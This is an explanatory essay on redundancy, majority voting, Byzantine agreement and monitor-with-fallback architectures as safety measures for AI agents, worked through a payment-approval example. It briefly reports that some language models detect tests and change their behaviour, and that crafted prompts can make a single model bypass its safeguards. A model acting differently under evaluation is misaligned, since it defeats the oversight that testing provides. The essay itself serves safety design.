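# Redundancy, ensembles and multi-agent checking as safety architectures for AI systems

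## Redundancy in engineering and the idea of applying it to AI

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one component that can do or check the same job. An airliner carries more than one flight computer so that it can still land if one fails. Reactors and spacecraft also use redundancy, which is especially important in spacecraft because broken parts are hard to replace. Researchers have recently proposed applying the same principle to AI, by having several models vote on a decision that could do harm or having one model check another's work. The engineering behind these proposals is about seventy years old, and its history includes some instructive accidents.

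### Faults, failures and shared causes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out definitions that grew out of a committee's work since 1980. In simplified form, a fault is a defect in a component, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results if the error reaches the outside. A fault can lie dormant for years until a particular input activates it. In machine learning, "error" usually just means a wrong answer, so readers of both literatures have to watch for the difference.

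Whether identical copies protect against a fault depends on its cause. Random hardware faults, such as a worn-out memory chip or a bit flipped by radiation, will probably not hit two machines in the same second. Engineers therefore treat them as roughly independent, and a few identical copies give good protection. A design fault is a mistake in the program or its specification. Copying the program copies the mistake, so copies that receive the same input all fail at once. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept identical channels as a defence against physical faults, but require separate designs and implementations for design faults that show up reliably.

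Engineers call deliberate difference of this sort diversity. Its best-known form in software is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs separately from one specification and the system votes on the outputs. Diversity is meant to prevent common-cause failure, where several components fail together because of one cause. That cause might be a design fault present in every copy, a shared power supply, or a sensor that feeds the same false reading to all the computers.

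### Voting two out of three

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. He used a "majority organ", a device whose output follows the majority of its inputs. Engineers now call it a voter, the part that compares the members' outputs and selects one. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated the reliability gained by using three identical modules and a voter instead of a single module.

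Their calculation carries over to an AI example. A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the program predicts well how passages from a huge collection of text continue, and then train it further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its output has effects outside the conversation: it opens an invoice, looks up the supplier, fills in a bank transfer. Suppose a firm lets an agent prepare its payments. Before any money moves, three language models from different companies each examine the payment and answer "approve" or "block", and the payment goes ahead if at least two approve. Some payments are bad, because the invoice is a forgery, say, or the account number belongs to a thief. Each model alone wrongly approves 1% of the bad ones. (Wrongly blocking a good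 payment is a separate kind of mistake with its own rate.)

Write p for the probability that one model wrongly approves a bad payment, and assume that the three models make their mistakes independently. All three approve with probability p³. A particular pair approves while the remaining model blocks with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three possible pairs, so exactly two approve with probability 3p²(1 − p). These cases cannot happen together, so their probabilities add:

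p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 0.03%. A single model would let through about 1,000 out of 100,000 bad payments, and the vote would let through about 30.

The gain depends heavily on how good the members already are:

| One model wrong | Two-out-of-three vote wrong | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | about 330 times fewer failures |
| 1% | 0.03% | about 34 times fewer |
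| 10% | 2.8% | about 3.6 times fewer |
| 30% | 21.6% | about 1.4 times fewer |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 60% | 64.8% | more failures |

Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy supplements good components but does not replace them. It can make an already reliable system much more reliable, but it does not help when reliability is below one half.

Lyons and Vanderkulk first assumed a voter that never fails and then dropped that assumption, which is worth dropping for the payments too. If the program that counts the votes has a bug that makes it pass one in every thousand bad payments by itself, the whole system fails on roughly 0.13% of bad payments, and the voter causes most of those failures. Their remedy was to triplicate the voters as well. A bank transfer still eventually reaches a single point where the money either moves or stays, so the code at that point should be very simple.

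Problems with the independence assumption are harder to fix. Multiplying p by p is valid only if the other two models are no more or less likely to be wrong when one is wrong. If the three models were copies that always gave the same answer, the vote would fail on 1% of bad payments, as often as a single model, at three times the cost.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same reasoning appears in a theorem about groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions in modern form. Competence requires that each voter have the same probability of being right, and that it be above one half. Independence requires that whether one voter is right be statistically independent of whether the others are. If both hold, the majority's probability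 of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. Under these conditions, a majority vote of five models, each with a 1% error rate, would wrongly approve about 0.001% of bad payments, compared with 0.03% for three.

Voters who do not influence one another are not necessarily independent. A secret ballot prevents influence, as does running three models on separate servers, but the voters can still err together because the same things act on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared ways of looking at a question, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat in the room. For the three models, the shared evidence is the invoice. They share an outlook because they were trained on much of the same public text, and a badly worded instruction sent to all three would be a shared circumstance.

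One can try to rescue the theorem by holding these common causes fixed and treating the votes as independent given the causes, but the competence condition then tends to fail. A model that is right about 99% of bad payments overall may be wrong about most of the skilful forgeries, and on those, adding models makes the wrong verdict more likely. The encyclopedia's entry rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as untenable. It keeps the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better, provided that the voters are competent more often than not across the circumstances they face.

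### Two cases from spaceflight

The Space Shuttle carried five identical general-purpose computers. During ascent and landing, four of them ran the same program on the same inputs and compared their output commands. NASA used four because it required the vehicle to stay fully operational after one failure and safe after two, according to a presentation by the contractor United Space Alliance (2007). If one computer failed, the other three could still identify a second faulty one by majority vote. With only two left, a disagreement would show that one was faulty but not which one.

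These measures did not protect against a mistake in the program that all four computers shared. The program had more than 400,000 words of code, and two NASA engineers, Humphrey and Price, estimated that testing every combination of its branches would take over 10,000 years of computing. NASA considered having an isolated team write a complete second version but judged it too expensive. Instead, it had a different contractor at a different site write a smaller backup program, which ran on the fifth computer. The backup received a little essential data from the primary computers but sent none back, so it could not contaminate them, and it took control only if the crew engaged it by hand.

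The Shuttle's backup software was not developed entirely independently of the primary system. Chevers recalled in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the backup's developers reused data from the primary system's testing to save money. In one test case, the two systems' results agreed closely, and both were wrong. The error would not have mattered much in flight, but the developers did more independent analysis afterward. No flight had needed the backup when Chevers wrote, so the Shuttle is good evidence that engineers took shared software faults seriously, but little evidence of how well a separately written program copes with one.

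The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows what happens without that precaution. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Both contained a routine from the older Ariane 4 that was useful only before lift-off but kept running for some 40 seconds afterwards. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle later, and put out diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The engine nozzles swung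 to their limits, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

No hardware had broken. Shutting down on any irregularity makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the other unit will almost certainly be fine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised the programme's culture of addressing only such faults. A separately written second unit might not have saved the flight, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. A second team working from the same document would not have known about the higher velocity either, although it might by luck have protected the conversion. The summary in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists both specification and design errors.

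### Why the transfer to AI is attractive

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found no broadly accepted technique for determining how often a machine-learning component will fail in ways that affect safety, and no agreed approach to showing that it meets its assurance requirements. The paper suggested that a system might rely on a single such component where little depends on it, but probably not otherwise. Thorough testing does not fully solve this problem for language models, because some can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about a large international review.

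deVadoss and Artzt (2025) argue in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* that several models might cover for one another if no single model can be certified as safe. They say that attackers can use carefully built prompts to get a single model to bypass its safeguards, and that mathematical verification does not scale to models of this size. They propose having several models answer the same question and letting the majority override a faulty one, even one with a Byzantine fault, which means that it may do anything, including sending different information to different peers. They recommend models with different architectures, training data and vendors, so that one flaw does not affect them all. The international review more broadly recommends layering several approaches to managing risk, as the policy institute IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*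 notes.

deVadoss and Artzt cite the Shuttle as validation. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the Shuttle's four voting computers guarded against broken hardware, and a model that approves a forged invoice is not broken in that sense. It is running as its training left it, which makes the mistake much more like a design fault. Language models do usually choose their words partly at random, so asking one model three times can weed out slips that vary from run to run. It does little about a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. That is the reason for taking the three payment models from three companies.

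The voting formula also needs a value for p, and Fenn and colleagues complained that nobody has an accepted way to obtain one. The firm can estimate p by running each model on known bad payments, but that sample will not include tricks that thieves invent later. Models from different vendors may also make the same mistakes. Early results come from programs that AI systems wrote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that voting reduced failures on average, although the versions shared faults. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting captured less than half the gain that independence would have given.

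## Choosing an arrangement: voting, Byzantine agreement, or a checker with a fallback

A designer has to decide which failure the redundancy should remove, and whether a wrong action would be worse than no action. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe two ways a protection system, such as the equipment that shuts down a reactor, can fail. It is a failure of omission if the equipment leaves a dangerous reactor running, and a failure of commission if it shuts down a healthy one. In the payments example, letting a forged invoice through is an omission, and blocking an honest invoice is a commission. Adding a component that can stop a payment reduces omissions but increases commissions.

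The choice depends heavily on whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without doing harm. A reactor can shut down and a payment can usually wait a day, but an aircraft in flight has no such state.

### Voting

Voting needs a working voter, members that do not usually err together, and outputs that a program can compare. Verdicts such as "approve" and "block" are easy to compare, but free text is harder because two models can recommend the same thing in different words. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to a common set of options, such as a list of possible commands, before the vote. If that would lose too much information, one alternative is consensus sampling, which releases a text only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it.

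The voting rule determines which error the system favours. Under a majority rule, two of the three models must approve a payment. Under a single-veto rule, any one model can stop it. With yes-or-no verdicts, a single-veto rule is the same as requiring unanimous approval. Single veto and unanimity differ when there are more than two options, because three route planners may each propose a different road without objecting to the others. Reactor protection often works by single veto. Littlewood and Rushby report that either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor at the British plant Sizewell B. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired.

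Suppose that each payment model wrongly blocks 2% of good payments, in addition to wrongly approving 1% of bad ones, and that all these mistakes are independent:

| Rule for approving | Bad payments approved | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model approves | 3.0% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three approve | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| All three approve (single veto) | 0.0001% | 5.9% |

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments are bad, and that a clerk spends $5 worth of time on each good payment the models block. Compared with the majority rule, the veto sends about 5,760 more good payments to the clerk, which costs about $29,000, and prevents only 0.03 more bad payments on average. The veto is worth its extra false alarms only if a typical bad payment costs nearly $1 million.

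That result depends heavily on the models making independent mistakes. If two of them make the same mistakes and the third is independent, the majority rule repeats the pair's verdict and approves an average of one of the 100 bad payments, while the veto approves an average of 0.01. The veto now requires about 1,960 extra checks, which cost $9,800, so it is worth using once a typical bad payment costs about $10,000. Overlap between the models' mistakes therefore strengthens the case for a veto, provided that at least one model still makes different mistakes.

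A veto also lets one broken or hostile member stop every payment, which a majority rule prevents. deVadoss and Artzt propose unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. For example, a firm could require a majority for small invoices and unanimity for large ones.

### Agreement without a trusted voter

Sometimes nobody can supply a voter that everyone trusts. For example, four companies might run a payment service together but refuse to accept each other's counts, so each company's computer has to collect the votes itself. A computer with a Byzantine fault can then send "approve" to one computer and "block" to another, leaving the sound computers with different totals.

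*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, illustrates the difficulty with generals camped around a city who must agree on a common plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying, because he would hear the same messages either way. He must obey in case the commander is loyal, so he attacks. If the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant retreats for the same reason, and the two loyal generals act differently. Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the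 three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard, including his own. If the commander is loyal, at most one lieutenant is lying, so each loyal lieutenant hears the true order at least twice. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hear the same three orders, so they act alike.

In general, tolerating f arbitrary faults takes 3f + 1 members without a trusted voter and 2f + 1 with one. With a trusted voter, each member sends one vote to one place, so it can't tell different peers different things, and f + 1 sound votes outnumber f faulty ones. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four members without the voter or three with it, and tolerating two takes seven or five.

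Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a protocol for networks such as the internet, where messages can arrive late or not at all. Members sign their messages, so nobody can misreport what another member sent. The protocol still needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, because messages can be delayed. A member cannot wait for all n members to answer, since the f faulty ones may never do so, and it must proceed after hearing from n − f. But the f members it has not heard from may be sound and merely slow, in which case f of the answers it has are from faulty members. The remaining n − 2f answers must outnumber those f, so n must exceed 3f.

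One member, the primary, proposes the order in which the group handles requests. With four members and f = 1, the protocol runs like this:

1. A client sends a request to the primary.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary gives the request a sequence number and sends the number to the other members, together with a short digital fingerprint of the request.
3. In the prepare phase, each member that has not already accepted a different request under that number sends a matching "prepare" message to all the others. A member is ready for the next phase when it holds the request, the primary's message and 2f matching prepare messages (here two) from different members.
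4. In the commit phase, each ready member sends everyone a "commit" message. It carries out the request after collecting 2f + 1 matching commits (here three), counting its own, and after finishing all requests with lower numbers.
5. The client accepts a result once f + 1 members (here two) have returned the same one.

The protection works because any two groups of three, drawn from four members, share at least two members, and at most one of those is faulty. For two different requests to get through under the same number, a sound member would have to support both, which sound members do not do. The commit phase preserves the order if the members suspect the primary of being faulty and replace it. A file service that Castro and Liskov built this way ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

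The members agree only on the order of requests. Before sending a prepare message, a member checks signatures and numbers, but not whether the request is wise. Each member then computes the result itself. Castro and Liskov require members to be deterministic, so the same request in the same state always produces the same result. The client therefore needs only two matching replies, because at least one comes from a sound member and all sound members give the same reply.

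Language models do not meet this requirement. Four models, all working as intended, may split two against two over an ambiguous invoice. The client can then receive two matching replies for "approve" and two for "block", and it acts on whichever pair arrives first. Turning off random sampling makes a single model more repeatable but does not make models from different companies agree. A better design would have the members use the protocol to agree on the list of votes, then apply a fixed counting rule to it. Because counting is deterministic, all sound members would get the same tally, though the verdicts they counted could still be wrong.

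### The deVadoss and Artzt architecture

deVadoss and Artzt base a safety architecture for AI on this protocol. They call the approach "radically new", though they also cite earlier robotics research that used Byzantine consensus. A system that must tolerate f faulty AI modules runs 3f + 1 of them, isolated from one another, on the same input. A consensus layer joins them, either as a dedicated voter or as an exchange of messages among the modules. In the message-passing version one module leads and proposes an output, the others signal that they have received it and are prepared to accept it, and the system acts once 2f + 1 modules have committed. If the leader cannot get agreement, another module takes over.

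In a continuous task such as driving, all modules process the same frame of sensor data and wait for consensus before starting on the next. A supervisor flags any module that deviates too often and restarts or replaces it. A restarted module gets the current state from its peers. deVadoss and Artzt leave it to future research to determine when the system should hand a decision to a human or a safe mode.

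They acknowledge the drawbacks. Tolerating one fault takes four times the computing, plus several rounds of messages, and the protocol works well only up to perhaps tens of members. Every module also receives the same personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the European rule that organisations should use no more of it than they need. The payment firm would have to show its invoices to four AI companies, any of which might leak them. Castro and Liskov say that their protocol does not stop a faulty member from leaking what it receives.

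The paper is a design proposal without experiments, and parts of the design need to be more precise. In the original protocol, a prepare message confirms that a member received a request under a certain sequence number. If AI modules confirm only that, they will all sign a leader's bad output and the system will accept it. If they sign only outputs they judge to be right, as deVadoss and Artzt seem to intend, the system is a vote that requires three of the four members to agree, and the protocol's contribution is to ensure that all members count the votes the same way.

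deVadoss and Artzt also set the threshold too low for a system of five modules that tolerates one fault. They would let an action proceed after three or four modules sign off, but the system needs four. The threshold of 2f + 1, which is three here, is for a group of exactly 3f + 1, or four modules. Among five modules, two groups of three may have only one member in common, and that member may be the faulty one.

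The larger problem is that modules can agree and still be wrong. deVadoss and Artzt write that consensus assures a correct outcome as long as the majority of modules are correct, which assumes most of what it is meant to show. They concede elsewhere that modules with a common bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and that the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than f modules at once. Their supervisor has the same weakness. If four modules share a blind spot and the fifth does not, the fifth keeps deviating from the others, and the supervisor will restart it.

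Their own driving example shows how this could go wrong. Five modules assess an object on the road. Four classify it as a plastic bag and vote to continue, one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt present this as the system correctly overriding a faulty module. But they also recommend giving the modules different sensors so that one can detect what the others miss, and a majority vote discards a detection made by only one module.

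How much weight the dissenter deserves depends on how often the majority fails together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one in 100 such objects is a person, each module gets 1% of objects wrong, the dissenter uses radar and the other four use cameras. If all errors are independent, the chance that the object is a person despite a four-to-one vote is about one in 100 million. If glare or an odd posture makes all four camera modules miss one person in every 1,000, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. If hitting a person is 10,000 times worse than braking for a bag, the car should brake whenever the chance exceeds about one in 10,000, so it should drive on in the first case and brake in the second.

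deVadoss and Artzt do acknowledge that a majority threshold can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. They add that Byzantine protocols lean towards caution because they take no action without a quorum. This works for a payment, where no quorum means no payment. A moving car has no such neutral option, since continuing is also an action.

A crash in March 2018, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona, shows a related danger in combining outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recount that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle. Because its method of merging the sensors' outputs kept switching between labels, it never determined where she was heading. The label mattered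 much less than the fact that something was in the road. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss using a separate safety component that could ignore labels and keep the car away from any object.

### A checker with a fallback

Such a component only has to recognise danger and hand over to something safe, so it need not drive as well as the main system. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, or more broadly runtime assurance. Fenn and colleagues describe its parts: a complex function that nobody can fully certify, a monitor that observes its inputs and outputs, a simpler alternative that engineers can certify, and a switch. The complex function stays in control until the monitor detects a violation, at which point the switch hands control to the alternative.

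A drone that must stay inside a certain block of airspace is a good candidate for a checker with a fallback. An AI system can fly the drone. Bloomfield and Rushby would have a conventional navigation system check its position and a conventional guidance system turn it back at the boundary. Neither system needs machine learning. Automatic emergency braking plays the corresponding role in driving.

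Aviation has long used simpler versions of this design. In one, a monitor disconnects a faulty component, which is acceptable if losing the function does little harm. In another, a backup takes over when the main component reports its own failure. Fenn and colleagues doubt that AI components can detect their own failures well enough for that, which is a reason to combine a separate monitor with a backup. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, down to level E. If the monitor and the backup both meet level A, current practice can allow the main component to meet only level C if it is conventional complex software. For an AI component, the monitor would have to detect every dangerous failure under all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can show that it does.

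Even so, adding a checker may be better than adding another complex member, because the checker's reliability is easier to argue for. Littlewood and Rushby make this argument using a system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Suppose A is complex and fails with probability pA when called on. If B is also complex, the two tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the probability that both fail is generally greater than the product of their failure probabilities.

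Now let B be so simple that it may contain no dangerous fault at all, and let pB be the probability that it does contain one. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. But whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B, the same in every situation, so it gives no information about whether A will fail this time. Given the values of pA and pB, the probabilities therefore multiply:

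probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

For the payments, B could be a few lines of code that release money only to accounts on a list that a clerk has verified by telephone. If the language model acting as A approves 1% of payments to thieves' accounts, and assessors see a 1% chance that the code contains a fault, the bound is 0.01%. This upper limit already allows for the worst overlap, in which faulty code releases every payment that A wrongly approves. Multiplying the error rates of two language models that each err 1% of the time also gives 0.01%, but that figure depends on their errors being independent, which nobody can take for granted.

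The bound leaves out causes that defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these, making the total roughly C + pA × pB. In their worked example, C is one in 100,000, pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, for a total of about two in 100,000. They took C from the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. A payment firm could not justify such a low figure, because a thief who persuades the clerk to add an account to the list defeats the checker, and the models will probably not flag the payment either.

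The inputs also depend on judgement. When Littlewood and Rushby wrote, nobody had experience of estimating the probability that a program is perfect. Assessors who see A fail may also doubt that the developers understood the task, and so lose confidence in B too. One partial remedy, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for pB, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

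False alarms need their own estimate, because a checker introduces them. For a main component under a monitor, the Littlewood and Rushby analysis gives a limit on risk per unit of time which, leaving out the parts that the two have in common, comes to:

c₁ × F × P₁ + c₂ × R × P₂

Here c₁ is the loss from a failure that the monitor misses, F is how often the main component fails, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. Similarly, c₂ is the loss from a false alarm, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, and R is how often they would then occur. Even a modest P₁ of one in 1,000 greatly reduces the risk from missed failures. But if c₂ is large, P₂ or R must be very small.

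A monitor can itself cause a dangerous failure, as one of the Airbus incidents that Littlewood and Rushby analyse shows. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign that a data connection had failed. The monitor worked as specified, but the roll rates were real, and its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to catch.

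In February 2005 an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The system had two computers for moving fuel and had selected the one it rated healthier, but that computer's commands were not reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels independently, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, but this rule in effect removed the independent monitor's veto when it was the one component in a position to use it. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning with little risk of false alarms.

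### Where AI lacks a simple checker or a safe fallback

The drone's checker is simple because the drone's position is easy to measure. A checker that must recognise pedestrians needs its own perception system, which usually relies on machine learning. That brings back the uncertainty the checker was meant to remove. Conventional emergency braking avoids this problem only by handling far fewer situations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

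A system can also check whether an input is unlike anything in the AI's training data. Fenn and colleagues point out that many detectors that do this are themselves built with machine learning. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, propose combining several detectors through a majority voter or plausibility checker. They rule out counting some popular techniques as separate votes because these depend on the same final step of the network, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

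For general-purpose language models, it is hard even to specify what a checker should look for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which could come from a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. The text can be identical in both cases, so a checker cannot distinguish them by the text alone. Protections inside the model depend on the same interpretation of the situation as its answer, so Bloomfield and Rushby want external checks built for each application, though they expect these to support only weak claims about safety. Checking is more promising if the AI can supply something like a formal proof with its answer, because a program can check the logic without knowing how the AI found it, although someone still has to establish that the premises are true.

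A safe fallback can be just as hard to find. An agent that is halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another cannot safely stop, because a half-finished move may be worse than a finished one or none. Designers can sometimes change the task to create a safe state, for example by having the agent work on a copy until someone accepts the result. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception.

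Nuclear plants combine several layers, partly because using the fallback is expensive. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it moves towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops the plant if the limitation system fails. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is there to make shutdowns rarer, so moderate reliability is enough. They propose the same division for self-driving cars, with a second, different AI system in the middle layer and conventional emergency braking as the fallback.

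The payment firm can borrow this too. Its fallback is to hold the money and ask a clerk, which is cheap as long as it does not happen too often. The account rule can do the job of the shutdown system, and the three models can look for the bad payments that no rule describes. The choice of voting rule then depends on the amount and the deadline:

| Fault to guard against | Costlier error | Arrangement | In the payment example |
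|---|---|---|---|
| Slips that vary from run to run or from model to model | Both cost about the same | Majority vote with a trusted voter | Two of three models must approve a small invoice |
| A mistake that two of the models have in common | Paying wrongly | Single veto | Any model can send a large invoice to the clerk |
| A broken or hostile model that blocks everything | Not paying | Majority vote | One model cannot hold up wages due today |
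| A member that sends different votes to different peers, with no trusted voter | Either | Byzantine agreement with 3f + 1 members | Four companies run a payment service together; a single firm with its own voter does not need this |
| A mistake that all the models make, where a simple rule can catch it | Paying wrongly | Checker with a fallback | Code holds any payment to an account that is not on the verified list |
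| A mistake that all the models make, where no simple rule can catch it | Paying wrongly | None of the three is enough | A real supplier inflates a bill; a person reviews every invoice above a set amount |

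## Estimating the gain when versions fail together

The 0.03% figure for the two-out-of-three payment vote depends on the models making their mistakes independently. Early advocates of N-version programming assumed the same about programs written by separate teams. If they were right, a voter could combine several mediocre programs into an extremely reliable system, and some advocates argued that developers could therefore save money by testing each program less. Experiments in the 1980s showed that the assumption was wrong. A simple model explains why and gives a more realistic estimate for the payment vote.

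### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test. It used 27 programs that students wrote from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program was the decision-making part of a simple anti-missile system. It takes up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks them against 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to the students because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it.

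The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. They all wrote in Pascal but chose their own methods and reference books. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, and Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from the 28th program's. They estimated that a million such cases corresponded to about 20 years of real operation.

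The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, or just under 1%. On average, a program failed on about 700 cases per million.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same case by chance. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If failures are independent, the probability P₀ that no program fails is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all the programs, of pᵢ times the product of the other programs' (1 − pⱼ). The probability that at least two fail is whatever remains:

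P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, this predicts about 127 such cases in a million at the observed failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed at once in two of those cases.

Random variation cannot explain the difference. In n independent tests, the number of coincident failures K should vary around nP with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)), which is about 11 here. Knight and Leveson divided the excess by the standard deviation:

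z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = 100.51

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

They found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The failures from another shared mistake overlapped far more. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. One program failed 231 times as a result and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

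Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and thought none of the common faults came from the specification. Shared teachers don't explain the overlap either, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

The experiment covered only one problem. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this application. They warned that N-version systems might be less reliable than theory predicted, but they did not say that the method was useless.

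### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, criticised the experiment in several papers, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that the students' programming process had been too casual. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed his published definition of the method, and that their programs were better than those in the experiments at UCLA, his university, that reported failure rates. The average program in Kelly's experiment failed on 27% of inputs, compared with 0.07% in theirs, although they acknowledged that Kelly might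 have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said the students had already tested their own programs and the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. They doubted that more testing would have helped much, because people who design tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. In a study by Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures.

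Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs produce the same wrong answer. If they are wrong in different ways, the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. Which side is right depends on whether the system has a safe state. The point makes no difference for the payments, because the models can only answer "approve" or "block", so two models that are wrong about the same payment always agree.

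Finally, the critics pointed to a later UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also noted that the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left little room for the programs to differ.

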